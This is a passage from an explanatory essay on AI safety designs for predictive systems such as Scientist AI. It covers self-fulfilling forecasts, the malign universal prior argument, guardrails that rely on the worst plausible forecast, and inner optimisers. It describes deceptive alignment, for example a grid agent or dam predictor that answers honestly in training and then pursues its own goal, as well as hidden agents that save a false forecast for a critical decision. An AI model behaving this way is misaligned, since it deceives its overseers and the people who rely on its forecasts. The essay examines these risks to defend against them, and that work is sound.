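Requirement 3.28 of their 2026 paper makes the predictor treat its own released answers as interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so it provides no evidence about what came before. Suppose 10% of banks are insolvent, and the newspaper's predictor warns about 90% of the insolvent ones and 10% of the sound ones. Someone who sees a warning should raise the probability that the bank is insolvent from 10% to 50%. But when the predictor works out what would happen if the newspaper printed a warning, it should keep the probability that the bank is already insolvent at 10%, because printing the warning can cause a run but can't change last year's accounts.

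Without this separation, a predictor could steer events by mistake. Suppose it infers that a certain answer would lead to an event to which it had assigned a low probability. It should raise the probability of the event given that answer. If it instead lowers the probability of the answer, it is selecting its answer based on what the answer would cause. To teach the distinction, Bengio and colleagues suggest training on explicit questions about interventions and on small artificial cases where a forecast affects its own outcome.

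Requirement 3.36 restricts the training signal. The objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions of the network must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Developers may train the predictor to estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the newspaper prints 0.99, but they may not keep whichever version of the network made the fewest errors after its forecasts appeared in print.

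The predictor can answer a separate question about each possible report, and the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, searches for self-consistent reports. If there are several, such as 0.02 and 0.99 at the bank, the scaffold, not the predictor, must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. For example, a rule that prefers the report with the lowest predicted harm selects 0.02. If no report is self-consistent, as with the traffic jam, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

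This is better than leaving the choice to a loss function or a starting point. However, someone is now deciding whether the bank survives, and the design only makes that decision visible. The design also requires the predictor to be right about how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published.

### A random walk that forecasts can steer

Besides banning certain training signals, which is a rule about code, Bengio and colleagues want a mathematical property that expresses the same idea. They define it using swaps of possible futures that leave the past unchanged and preserve every prior probability. Under Definition 5.2, a predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when such a swap is applied to both the question and its conditions. For a fair coin tossed after training, swapping heads and tails is allowed, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give both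 the same probability.

The exact posterior has this property, but invariance does not imply accuracy, because a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything has it too. A newly initialised network will almost certainly lack the property, because its errors are arbitrary. Bengio and colleagues therefore require each training step to treat a network and its swapped counterpart in the same way. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to test, and that the exact relation between the symmetry and the ban in Requirement 3.36 is still an open question.

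Example 5.6 of the paper illustrates the effect of the symmetry with a counter that starts at zero and moves one place right or left at each step. The probability of moving right equals the published forecast, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast between these limits is therefore self-consistent.

A predictor could use this freedom to move the counter to +10. It would forecast 3/4 whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The counter would reach +10 in 20 steps on average, and every forecast would be exactly correct. This is perhaps the clearest case of a perfectly calibrated predictor that still controls the outcome.

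Invariance rules this out. Swapping left and right preserves all the prior probabilities in the example, so the predictor must give a move right at any position the same probability as a move left at the mirror-image position. At zero, both probabilities must be 1/2. If the predictor pushes right at +5, it must push left at −5. The predictor that aims for +10 pushes right at both positions, so it isn't consequence-invariant.

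Bengio and colleagues point out that a target at zero has no such protection. A predictor satisfies the mirror condition if it forecasts a 1/4 chance of a step to the right when the counter is right of zero, 3/4 when it is left of zero, and 1/2 at zero. After 10,000 steps, an unsteered counter would typically be about 80 places from zero. With this predictor, its average distance from zero is one place.

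The mirror condition has another gap besides the one at zero. It allows a predictor to push the counter towards +10 when the counter is on the right and towards −10 when it is on the left. Such a predictor can't choose between the two, but it can make sure that the counter reaches one of them, so the condition doesn't prevent harm if both are harmful.

More symmetries give more protection. In Example 5.7, the counter moves around a circle, and a random draw after training decides where it starts. This makes all positions equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't aim for any of them. But real harms are rarely this interchangeable. A bank failure is less likely than survival and has different effects, so swapping them would change the prior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but they don't analyse this. In their safety theorem,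 invariance only has to remove one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors.

In the bank example, most of the protection comes from the simpler ban in Requirement 3.36. Training never compares two networks by what happened to the bank after the newspaper printed their forecasts, so it does not directly favor the one whose forecasts cause runs.

### When earlier forecasts become data

A predictor trained once on a fixed dataset soon goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to train it again later on a larger dataset that includes what happened after earlier forecasts. The first training run creates no incentive to manipulate this future data, since its own dataset is already fixed. But retraining restores a feedback loop between runs, because forecasts made after one run can affect the outcomes used as training data in the next.

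Suppose the first predictor published 0.99 for 100 banks, and 99 of them failed. Two hypotheses explain this equally well. According to *panic*, the forecasts caused the failures, and banks without a published forecast fail with probability 0.02. According to *weak*, these banks would have failed with probability 0.99 anyway. As with the hypotheses about the dam, more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If the prior favours *weak*, the next predictor will confidently repeat the forecast, even though no training signal has rewarded causing a bank run. The failures that follow will then seem to confirm the forecast.

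Scientist AI has two advantages over a system that only retrains on outcomes. Its data would include a record of each published forecast, so it can at least represent *panic*. If it gives both hypotheses equal weight, it will estimate the chance of failure at about 0.5 without a published forecast and 0.99 with one, and a guardrail could withhold the forecast. Developers can also easily find out which hypothesis is right by withholding some forecasts at random, as the counterfactual oracle does. If a single bank survives without a published forecast, that evidence favours *panic* over *weak* by 98 to 1.

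Another option is to limit the share of new data collected after earlier releases. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, covers a proof that retraining converges if little enough of the later training data is generated by previous models. However, a forecast that has stopped changing can still be wrong. Take the borrower whose default probability is 0.10 plus one and a half times the forecast. If half the training data predate any forecasts, retraining no longer drives the forecast to 1. The forecast settles at 0.40, but borrowers who receive it default with probability 0.70.

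Selection between runs is a greater concern, because it can bring back the incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied a similar problem in algorithms that can change the distribution of their own inputs. They tested learners that were meant to maximize only immediate reward and so had no reason to influence their later inputs. Some did so anyway when an outer process repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Because the outer process measured performance over a longer period, it favored learners whose earlier actions had made later rewards easier to get. Moving learners between environments, so that they did not inherit the effects of their own actions, helped to prevent this.

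The same could happen with predictors. Suppose a newspaper tries two versions, one that has settled on 0.02 and one on 0.99. After a year, their average losses are 0.098 and 0.056. If the newspaper keeps the version with the lower loss, it keeps the one that causes bank runs, even if no single training run broke Requirement 3.36.

Bengio and colleagues intend to exclude this, since they say outcomes after release must not shape the selection of future predictors. A careful developer could comply by comparing versions only on forecasts that nobody had read. It is harder to see how the rule could bind everyone else. Customers will compare rival companies by their published records, and companies with poor records will lose money and close. That competition also selects predictors, and no restriction on training code applies to it.

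### No incentive to steer, but still an effect

Even if all of this works and a predictor has no incentive to influence the world, its forecasts can still influence it. The weaker bank would fail with probability 0.6 if nobody published a forecast. If depositors still ignore any forecast below 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.99. Publishing that forecast is honest but raises the chance of failure by 39 percentage points, whereas a false forecast of 0.4 would leave it at 0.6 because depositors would ignore it.

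Training can't prevent this kind of harm, so the guardrail has to. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases the forecast with the odds if it withholds it. Publishing 0.99 raises the odds of failure from 1.5 to 99, a factor of 66, so a guardrail with any reasonable limit would withhold the forecast. A strength of this design is that the calculation doesn't depend on whether the predictor had the goal of making the bank fail.

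But withholding a forecast can also be a signal. If the newspaper prints a forecast for every bank each morning and one day leaves a bank out, its depositors may guess why and withdraw their money. If they do, the bank fails with probability 0.99 whether or not the newspaper prints the forecast. Because the guardrail measures only the difference between releasing and withholding, it will detect no added harm and allow the forecast. To avoid the bank run, the newspaper would have needed to adopt a policy before anyone asked about this bank, either to publish no forecasts about bank failures or to leave out many banks at random.

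## Goals inside the hypotheses

A predictor that is indifferent to the effects of its forecasts can still give weight to a hypothesis about someone who cares about them. At the dam, *defector* matched *world* on every ordinary day and understated the danger on the day of the flood. Suppose *defector* contains an agent who wants the valley to flood. That agent has a reason to forecast ordinary days well, because accurate forecasts preserve the hypothesis's weight until a false one would help cause the flood. The predictor has no goal and gives the hypothesis weight by applying Bayes' rule.

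Such an agent may exist only inside the hypothesis, or it may be real. If it is real, a perfectly accurate forecast of its behaviour can still be dangerous to use.

### Civilisations inside short programs

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's universal prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, may favour programs that contain agents. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. Suppose people use this prior to forecast the readings of a camera, and base important decisions on the forecasts. The argument then runs as follows:

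1. Short programs can generate whole universes, because the prior penalises length but not running time. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours, fit into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life evolves, and an instruction for reading out data.
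2. In some of these universes, agents evolve and gradually gain control of their surroundings.
3. Some of the agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe carries weight in the universal prior, and that they could influence anyone who uses it to make decisions.
4. They work out which places in their universe a short program would be most likely to read data from, and take control of those places.
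5. They simulate universes like ours to find out what the camera will show, and write out the same data. Their program predicts well, so it keeps its weight. When an important decision comes up, they write something else.

The agents' program also has to be short compared with honest programs that predict equally well. An honest program could simulate our universe, but it would also have to locate the camera. Specifying one cubic centimetre of the observable universe during one second of its history takes about 350 bits. The agents' program can leave out these bits because the agents can aim at places where someone is using the universal prior to make an important decision.

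Suppose there are 10³⁰ such decisions, the agents divide their efforts equally among them, and one civilisation in 1,000 tries this. Reproducing our camera's data then takes 100 bits for the choice of decision, 10 for the civilisation's choice to try, and 128 for Xu's 16 bytes, or 238 bits in total. The honest program needs 350 bits plus those for the laws of physics and the camera's image encoding, so the agents' program would have at least 2¹¹² times as much weight.

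But the result depends on the figure of 10³⁰, which is invented. With 10²⁰⁰ decisions, the agents would need 802 bits, and the honest program would win if the laws of physics and the encoding took less than about 450 bits.

A lead of 112 bits would not violate the error bound, which allows a total error of 693 nats if the honest program is 1,000 bits long. The agents could assign a probability of only 0.001 to the actual outcome eleven times and still outweigh the honest program. They would lose about 10 bits of their lead each time if the honest program was nearly certain of the right answer.

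### Where the argument could fail

Xu responds to the objection that treachery makes a program longer, as the clause "until a flood day" did for *defector*. Xu argues that the agents' program needs no such clause because it specifies only a universe, and the agents who evolve there choose when to stop predicting honestly.

It is harder to explain how the agents could control the output. They can't observe which part of their universe the program reads, or how it turns what it reads into data. Suppose the program has 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. Guessing the right one of the 3⁸⁰ possible combinations would take about 127 bits, more than the agents' lead in the example. Christiano's response, as Xu reports it, is that a program that isn't manipulated also has to read its data from a complicated place, so both kinds of program face this difficulty.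 The argument then depends on which program can specify its output in fewer bits, and both sides have had to guess.

A program could also use the agents' shortcut without containing agents. It could search many universes for important decisions that rely on the universal prior, and then reproduce the data. This program would locate the camera in as few bits, but nobody inside it would have a reason to lie. If this harmless program is shorter than one in which a suitable civilisation evolves, it gets most of the weight.

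The agents also need enormous computing power. In a 2024 discussion of the blogger nostalgebraist's post *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, a sceptic pointed out that the agents can control the prior only if doing so takes far less computation than using it. Another participant replied that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

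A designer can penalise long computations. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a "speed prior", which favours data that a program can compute quickly. In the version Xu describes, a program's penalty includes the logarithm of its running time, so a computation of 10⁵⁰ steps adds 166 bits. That would more than cancel the agents' lead over a quick approximate model, such as a weather model. It would not help an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning, because that program takes just as long to run. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program might run a slower search inside itself, so a speed penalty may not remove every agent.

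The choice of programming language matters too. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses the objection that the prior depends on this arbitrary choice, and the standard answer that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. But before they converge, agents could concentrate on versions in which their own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a suitable version. He suggests choosing the language based on precise historical details, so that the agents would have to simulate our history exactly to know which version we use.

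Civilisations with different aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu replies that the simplest civilisation could have most of the influence, since weight falls exponentially with complexity. If 100 civilisations were equally influential, each could act with 1% probability, a penalty of only 6.6 bits.

The error bound is more reassuring, since agents who keep lying lose their influence. But the bound doesn't cover a world that reacts to the predictor's forecasts, as the bank's depositors did. Agents who save their lie for a single irreversible decision also lose their influence only after the damage is done, though they can do little harm when the stakes are low.

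### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) presents a much simpler version of the argument. In his example, humanity asks an honest and highly intelligent oracle whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. The oracle has to forecast whether the president will approve of the outcome ten years later.

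The oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a crucial moment takes few resources, so most oracles in its position may be in simulations. Someone who wanted to influence real oracles could run many such simulations and show the president approving only when humanity surrenders. If the oracle thinks the simulators probably favour the aliens, it will predict approval after surrender.

Suppose the real probability of approval is 0.8 after war and 0.3 after surrender, but the oracle assigns probability 0.99 to being in a simulation of this kind. It then forecasts 0.008 for war and 0.993 for surrender. If it really does not know whether it is in a simulation, these forecasts are not lies, but they are useless to the people who asked, who may have good reason to think they are real.

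Matolcsi mainly blames asking for probabilities when the decision depends on expected value. A real decision could affect much of the universe, while one made in a low-compute simulation affects very little. If the real decision matters a million times as much, weighting both cases by their importance brings the forecasts back to almost exactly 0.8 and 0.3.

Building that weighting into the predictor would make its answers depend on what people value as well as on evidence. A safer option would be to leave the predictor unchanged and ask it what will happen, assuming it isn't in a simulation. This works if the predictor interprets the assumption as intended, but it doesn't help if nearly all the weight is on a hypothesis in which simulators control the data and the predictor doesn't count their world as a simulation.

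According to a review of Xu's post, both versions of the argument require a predictor that favours simple explanations, reasons well enough to consider who might be simulating it, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Given the last requirement, an honest hypothesis has to explain why these particular observations reached this particular machine, whereas a hypothesis about simulators who chose the machine as their target explains this easily. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he had before, for the related reason that Solomonoff's predictor doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. He still had many reservations, and one commenter expected the argument to fail when formalised.

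Scientist AI may be less exposed to this problem, because its hypotheses are causal models of statements about the world rather than predictions of a single stream of sensor data. An honest model would not need hundreds of bits to locate a camera. It would still need to explain how particular statements came to be in the dataset, but their dates, authors and venues would help.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues mention a posterior that explains the data "through a hidden strategic actor" as a possible source of dangerous outputs. They answer that a harmful plan would require the guardrail's answers to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. That is a reasonable answer if the danger comes from the network's errors, but if the posterior itself gives the hidden-actor explanation a lot of weight, a network can reproduce the actor's false forecasts without departing from the posterior.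 Bengio and colleagues exclude this case from their theorem by assuming that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. They also exclude cases in which someone has engineered the prior or the data collection to steer the posterior towards harm.

Matolcsi thinks the argument probably doesn't matter in practice, at least in the medium term, and Xu allows that it may not matter in the real world because the universal prior is so hard to compute. No real network evaluates every program, and no experiment has shown a simulated civilisation capturing a predictor. I think the argument is a counterexample to the claim that an error bound rules out goals, but it provides little evidence about how often trained networks would have this problem.

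### Correctly predicting a misaligned author

Real agents create a more ordinary problem, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Suppose a researcher gives a predictor the title of a future paper that solves a very difficult technical problem and asks for the rest of the text. The prediction depends on who would likely have written such a paper. If the most likely author is an AI system with harmful goals, an accurate continuation will contain what that system would write, including any flaws it would hide in the paper.

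This becomes more serious as people ask for better work. Suppose that people will write 90% of papers in the relevant year, AI systems with good aims 6%, and misaligned AI systems 4%. Suppose also that a person has a 0.1% chance of producing a paper as good as the one requested, and either kind of AI has a 30% chance.

| Author | Share of all papers | Chance of a paper this good | Share of papers this good |
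|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 0.001 | 3% |
| AI with good aims | 6% | 0.3 | 58% |
| Misaligned AI | 4% | 0.3 | 39% |

If the researcher asks for an ordinary paper, which any of the possible authors could write, a sampled continuation has a 4% chance of imitating a misaligned AI. Asking for an exceptional paper raises the chance to 39%. The predictor has made no error in either case, and more accuracy would not help. The harm comes from sampling a text and using it, which lets the predicted author act in the real world.

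Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing what to condition on. They could ask for a text from before advanced AI existed, or for work that a group of people could plausibly have produced. But a condition may be hard to believe. Suppose an exceptionally good paper is labeled as written by a person in 2019. Assume that one such label in 10,000 is false, that a person in 2019 had a one in a million chance of writing something this good, and that whoever forged the label had a 30% chance. The label is then false with a probability of 97%, so the predictor should again expect an AI author. To get a text that is probably human-written, researchers have to ask for less impressive work or find better evidence of who wrote it.

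Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to treat expressions of goals in its data as evidence to explain, rather than as behaviour to imitate. Instead of having it continue a document, someone could ask it how likely a proposed solution is to be correct, and a misaligned author's words would be just one more piece of evidence. This is much safer than sampling text, provided the predictor can judge whether the solution is correct. The problem returns if the surrounding code uses the predictor to sample what an excellent programmer would write, then runs the result.

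Misaligned AI systems could also write text to influence the next predictor trained on it. Recording that text as something its author said, not as fact, helps the predictor account for the author's motives. But Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has chosen the observations adversarially, which becomes harder to ensure as AI systems write more of the available text.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

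A single deliberately false prediction can be disastrous, so some defences don't allow an action based on one hypothesis alone, even if that hypothesis has most of the weight.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) analyses the kind of cautious imitator that Michael Cohen described in 2021. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act. The cut-off α determines which models count as plausible, and a lower α includes more.

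Suppose a malign model of the dam's engineer has 99% of the weight and the true model has 1%. The two models' predictions have agreed for years. Today the malign model predicts that she will certainly open the floodgates, and the true model predicts that she will certainly keep them closed. An imitator that sampled from the Bayesian average would open the gates with probability 0.99. The cautious imitator, with α at 0.001, gives both actions probability zero and asks her. She keeps the gates closed, so the malign model loses all its weight. An agent inside a hypothesis can force the imitator to ask a question, but can't make it do anything the true model rules out.

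As long as the true model counts as plausible, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. The human may also take the action when asked, so if the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of the action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the human always in charge. For example, if the human would take an action with probability 0.001 and the imitator asks a tenth of the time, the total probability is at most 0.0011.

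Cohen and colleagues extend this limit from single actions to whole sequences of events. Earlier theory covered only environments that restart, such as a driving simulator that supplies a new car after every crash. Their result holds in any environment, including one that never restarts. They assume only that the true model of how the human acts is on some countable list of models. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight. Designers have to estimate that weight because they don't know which model is the true one.

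This protection can require a lot of questions. With 2²⁰ equally weighted models that each make definite predictions, following the majority limits the imitator to 20 mistakes, any one of which might be disastrous. If the imitator acts only when all the remaining models agree, it will make no mistakes, but it may have to ask up to 1,048,575 questions because each answer might eliminate only one model.

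When models give probabilities instead of definite predictions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite. If that sum is at most B, the expected fraction of the first T steps on which the imitator asks is at most ∛(B/T). This fraction tends to zero as T grows, but slowly in the worst case. With B = 1,000, the bound is 10% for the first million steps and 1% for the first billion.

The imitator did much better in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local food and a photogenic interior. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models. A client leaves if the recommendations become evidence for the wrong preferences with a likelihood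 ratio above 100. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run and no client left. Requests occur on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked questions on roughly 4% of requests.

This is encouraging, but the simulation's list of models was short and included the true one. The malign models in Christiano's argument would be much better at imitating the true model, and their predictions would differ from its predictions only when it mattered.

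### Judging harm by the worst plausible forecast

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues apply the same caution to forecasts of harm. They consider a set of theories that all fit the data, one of which is correct. If nine theories give an action a 0.001 chance of causing harm and a tenth gives it 0.5, the average is about 0.05, which is far too low if the tenth theory is correct. The highest forecast in the set is always at least as high as the correct one.

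Some hypotheses are much more plausible than others, so their weights matter. For independent observations from a single source, the paper multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its probability of harm and uses the forecast of the hypothesis with the largest product. The theorem states that, from some point on, this forecast is at least as high as the true probability of harm. It assumes that the set of hypotheses is countable, the true one is included with a positive prior weight, and no two give the same probabilities to all possible observations. An operator can't tell from the theorem when that point has been reached.

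When data are not independent, the paper uses the highest forecast in the plausible set to limit harm. This limit holds throughout with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The table shows the rules applied to the flood at the dam after twenty ordinary days. In the altered prior, *world* starts at 0.03 and *report* at 0.47.

| Rule for the probability that the dam fails | Original prior | Altered prior |
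|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Forecast of the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Highest forecast in the plausible set, α = 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the altered prior, *world* has a posterior weight of 0.05 and *report* has 0.78. Their products are 0.045 and 0.078, so the rule for independent data selects *report*. As a result, an operator with an evacuation threshold of 0.2 does not evacuate the valley. This is consistent with the theorem because *world* and *report* differ only during floods. The first observation that distinguishes them may take 27 years to arrive if floods come on one day in 10,000.

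The plausible set gives the right warning under both priors because it doesn't matter how far *world* is behind, as long as its weight is above the cut-off. With α = 0.1, *world* would drop out of the set under the altered prior and the forecast would be 0.10. With α = 0.0002, the guarantee holds with 99% probability even though *world* began with a weight of only 0.03.

That safety comes with some unnecessary evacuations. *Chance*, which always gives failure a probability of 0.5, stays in the plausible set until fourteen days of data have reduced its weight enough. The operator therefore evacuates the valley on each of the first fourteen mornings, although all fourteen are ordinary.

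A richer set of hypotheses makes this much worse. A universal prior includes hypotheses on which the dam behaves normally except that it is certain to fail on a particular day. Suppose the exception adds 24 bits, 20 of which specify the day, so that there is one such hypothesis for each of the first million days or so. If *world* began with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, a 99% guarantee needs α to be about 10⁻⁸, and a 24-bit exception is still plausible at that level even after *world* has gained most of the weight. Ordinary data refute each of these hypotheses only after its day has passed, so the operator would evacuate every morning for almost 2,900 years.

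Real designs could give such exceptions less weight or require causal laws to stay the same over time, as the 2026 paper does. The operator could also raise α and accept a greater risk of losing the true hypothesis. The explosion game in the 2024 paper showed the same trade-off on a small scale, with known types of hypotheses and an exact record of harm. Outside the game, an agent might also tamper with the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that it could seek out states where harm occurs but the data indicate otherwise.

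Pessimism also prevents an agent inside a hypothesis from getting a dangerous action approved by understating the harm, because the true hypothesis gives a higher forecast and the guardrail uses the highest. But the agent can block a safe action by predicting a disaster. If a company is considering ten safe plans, a malign agent inside a plausible hypothesis could block nine and leave only the one it prefers. That plan would still be safe according to the true hypothesis, so the company would lose good options but would not suffer the specified harm.

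How well these defences work depends on how far the true hypothesis is behind the leading one. In the dam example, *world* had a twentieth of the weight, and a modest α was enough to keep it in the set. In the simulated civilisation example, the honest program was behind by a factor of 2¹¹², so including it would require an α below about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. The guardrail would then also have to take into account nearly every other hypothesis within 112 bits of the leader, and would approve almost nothing.

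## Goals the trained network might acquire

The last section discussed the goals of agents that a hypothesis describes. A real predictor is a neural network, and training automatically adjusts its millions or billions of numerical weights until its answers come close to the posterior. Even if no hypothesis contained an agent, the network could contain an inner optimiser, a process that selects outputs to reach an objective of its own.

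*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard account of how this could happen. Under its definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced humans, who search for plans that serve their own objectives and sometimes decide not to have children.

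### When search is worth learning

Training can improve a network by building up rules of thumb for particular tasks, or by building a general search procedure that the network runs afresh on each task. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two in a simple model. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the range of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, and there are N kinds of task, each of which needs different rules. A search procedure that contributes x bits to every task costs f(x) bits to build. Each task then benefits from

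(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose a network can use 100 bits either for search, which gives every kind of task one bit, or for rules, which are divided among the kinds of task. Rules are better with ten kinds of task, because each gets 10 bits, but worse with 10,000, because each gets only 0.01 bits. A predictor that takes any question in ordinary language has to handle an enormous variety of tasks, so if this model is right, training would probably favour search.

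Another reason to expect the network to learn search is that training tends to favour compact solutions, and a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A network that predicts people also has to represent how they plan, and training could lead it to use the same planning process to choose its own outputs.

Training may not produce an inner optimiser, meaning a network that itself searches for ways to meet a goal. Training changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss, and a search procedure may not reduce the loss at all until most of its parts are in place. Limits on running time also favour stored rules over search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimisers, and they said that the conditions that produce them were very poorly understood.

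An inner optimiser can be harmless if it searches only for the best forecast for the current question, because it is then just an efficient way to predict. The worry is that its objective might extend beyond that question.

### Two networks with the same loss

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will have five runs, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B in one of those two runs, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, training leaves its objective alone and it can go to B in the other three runs. An agent that knows all this does best by going to A until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

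A predictor could in principle answer accurately during training and pursue a different goal afterward. Suppose one network returns the probability it calculates that a dam will fail. A second network calculates the same probability but also estimates whether the question comes from training. If so, it returns the probability unchanged. If not, it returns whatever answer best serves its objective of flooding the valley. Log loss depends on the probability a network returns, not on how the network calculated it, so the two networks have the same loss on every training example. On a flood day after training, the first network gives failure a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1.

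According to the 2019 paper, deceptive alignment can occur only if the network has an objective that extends across updates to its weights, represents what training selects for, and predicts that this selection will eventually end.

A capable predictor could easily acquire the relevant knowledge. A network that forecasts technology stocks, for example, may receive data on current AI methods and infer from them how developers trained it. It could also assign some probability to training ending, as it would for any other process. The long-range objective is harder to explain. Hubinger and colleagues think its most plausible source is a training setup that encourages it, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect later ones. Predicting a fixed dataset has no such effects. The argument that predictors could become deceptive therefore rests on the premise that a long-range objective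 can arise even though training never rewards one.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that the 2019 paper's examples of deceptive alignment are all about reinforcement learning. They think it is a mistake to extend the conclusion, without a separate argument, to networks that learn to predict people.

Developers could try to make training and use look identical. If the agent on the grid could not tell which run it was in, its best policy would be to go to B at random more than half the time, and developers would catch it in training more than three times in four. However, people want predictors to answer new questions, which would differ from those in training. Hubinger and colleagues add that a network could recognise the end of training from something as subtle as the factors of a very large number, which nobody could have computed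 during training.

### Whether a good predictor has to plan

An older argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in 2008, tries to explain where a dangerous objective would come from. To answer a hard question, a network has to choose which parts of the input to process further, which line of reasoning to continue and when to stop. Training shapes these choices to make the forecast accurate. If the network later becomes able to obtain more computing power or control the events it forecasts, it might use those abilities for the same purpose. For example, a network that predicts camera images could make them trivial to predict by taking over the camera and feeding it a blank picture forever.

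The argument depends on the premise that a tendency to select useful computations will generalise into a tendency to select useful actions in the world. This doesn't follow from generality alone, because a predictor could contain the information needed to take over a camera without ever using it to select its outputs.

One reply is that training would remove such a tendency. If part of the network made today's forecast slightly worse to make tomorrow's questions easier, training on a fixed dataset would penalise the worse forecast. The easier questions would never appear in the dataset, so nothing would offset the penalty. Defenders of the argument answer that a sufficiently capable network would do this only after training was over, and so would never be penalised.

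A network that predicts well in training as part of a plan to act differently in use would have a perfect training record. So would a network that predicts well in training and then crashes, or one that then gives the same answer to every question. Their equal loss makes all of these networks possible, but it doesn't make the planning one especially likely. Training would probably also have to produce clumsy planners first, which would mistake training for use, and it would correct their errors. People disagree about whether those corrections would remove the planning or make it more careful. The answer depends on which networks training tends to find among those that fit the data equally well, and there is no accepted way to calculate this.

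Cohen and Hutter dispute the generalisation more directly. Any process that chooses computations for their effects needs a model of those effects. A narrow model covers only what happens inside the computation until it produces a forecast, while a broad model also covers how the running computer affects the rest of the world. The two models make the same predictions during training, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect outside the machine until it finishes. Cohen and Hutter expect the process to use the narrow model because it is simpler, and therefore never to look for ways of influencing the world.

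One objection is that a good predictor needs a detailed model of the Earth anyway, which includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model would cover only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, a process also has to model the actions it won't take, and connecting those actions to a model of the Earth requires extra machinery.

This answer holds only if the extra machinery has no other use in training. That is plausible for a network that only predicts human text, but less so for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues want to train it on what would happen if it released each possible answer. The network would then need a model that connects its own outputs to the world, including outputs it never gives. It could use that model to predict the effects of its outputs, though something would still have to lead it to choose outputs by those effects.

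Steven Byrnes looked for a similar barrier in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. He expects predictors to contain inner optimisers, which doesn't worry him as long as each step of the computation is there because of its effects within the algorithm. Those effects would be the same if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. The dangerous steps are those that are there because of their effects on the outside world. Byrnes argues that adding a few such steps to a predictor that had none would not improve its score, so gradual training would not push it towards them.

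He calls this a hunch and gives a possible counterexample. Some people take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, and a few may occasionally act to influence whoever is running it. If they are right, their brains have gone from processing within a program to trying to affect the world outside it, even though no training signal rewarded that change.

A critic thought that training might produce deception because deception is simple. Byrnes replied that a predictor unable to plan in the real world should be even simpler and would predict just as well. The critic thought that planning adds little to the abilities that prediction needs anyway, such as modelling the world and comparing strategies. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the premise that real-world planning adds complexity to a network that already models people who plan.

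### How much description a goal needs

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is the easiest objective to instil in a network among the potentially safe and competitive approaches they know of. Their usual argument for deceptive alignment assumes that the intended objective is complicated. A network that has learned to satisfy human preferences needs a description of those preferences, or at least of where to find them in its model of the world. A deceptive network can have a simpler goal, such as making paperclips, and work out what its trainers want to see when needed.

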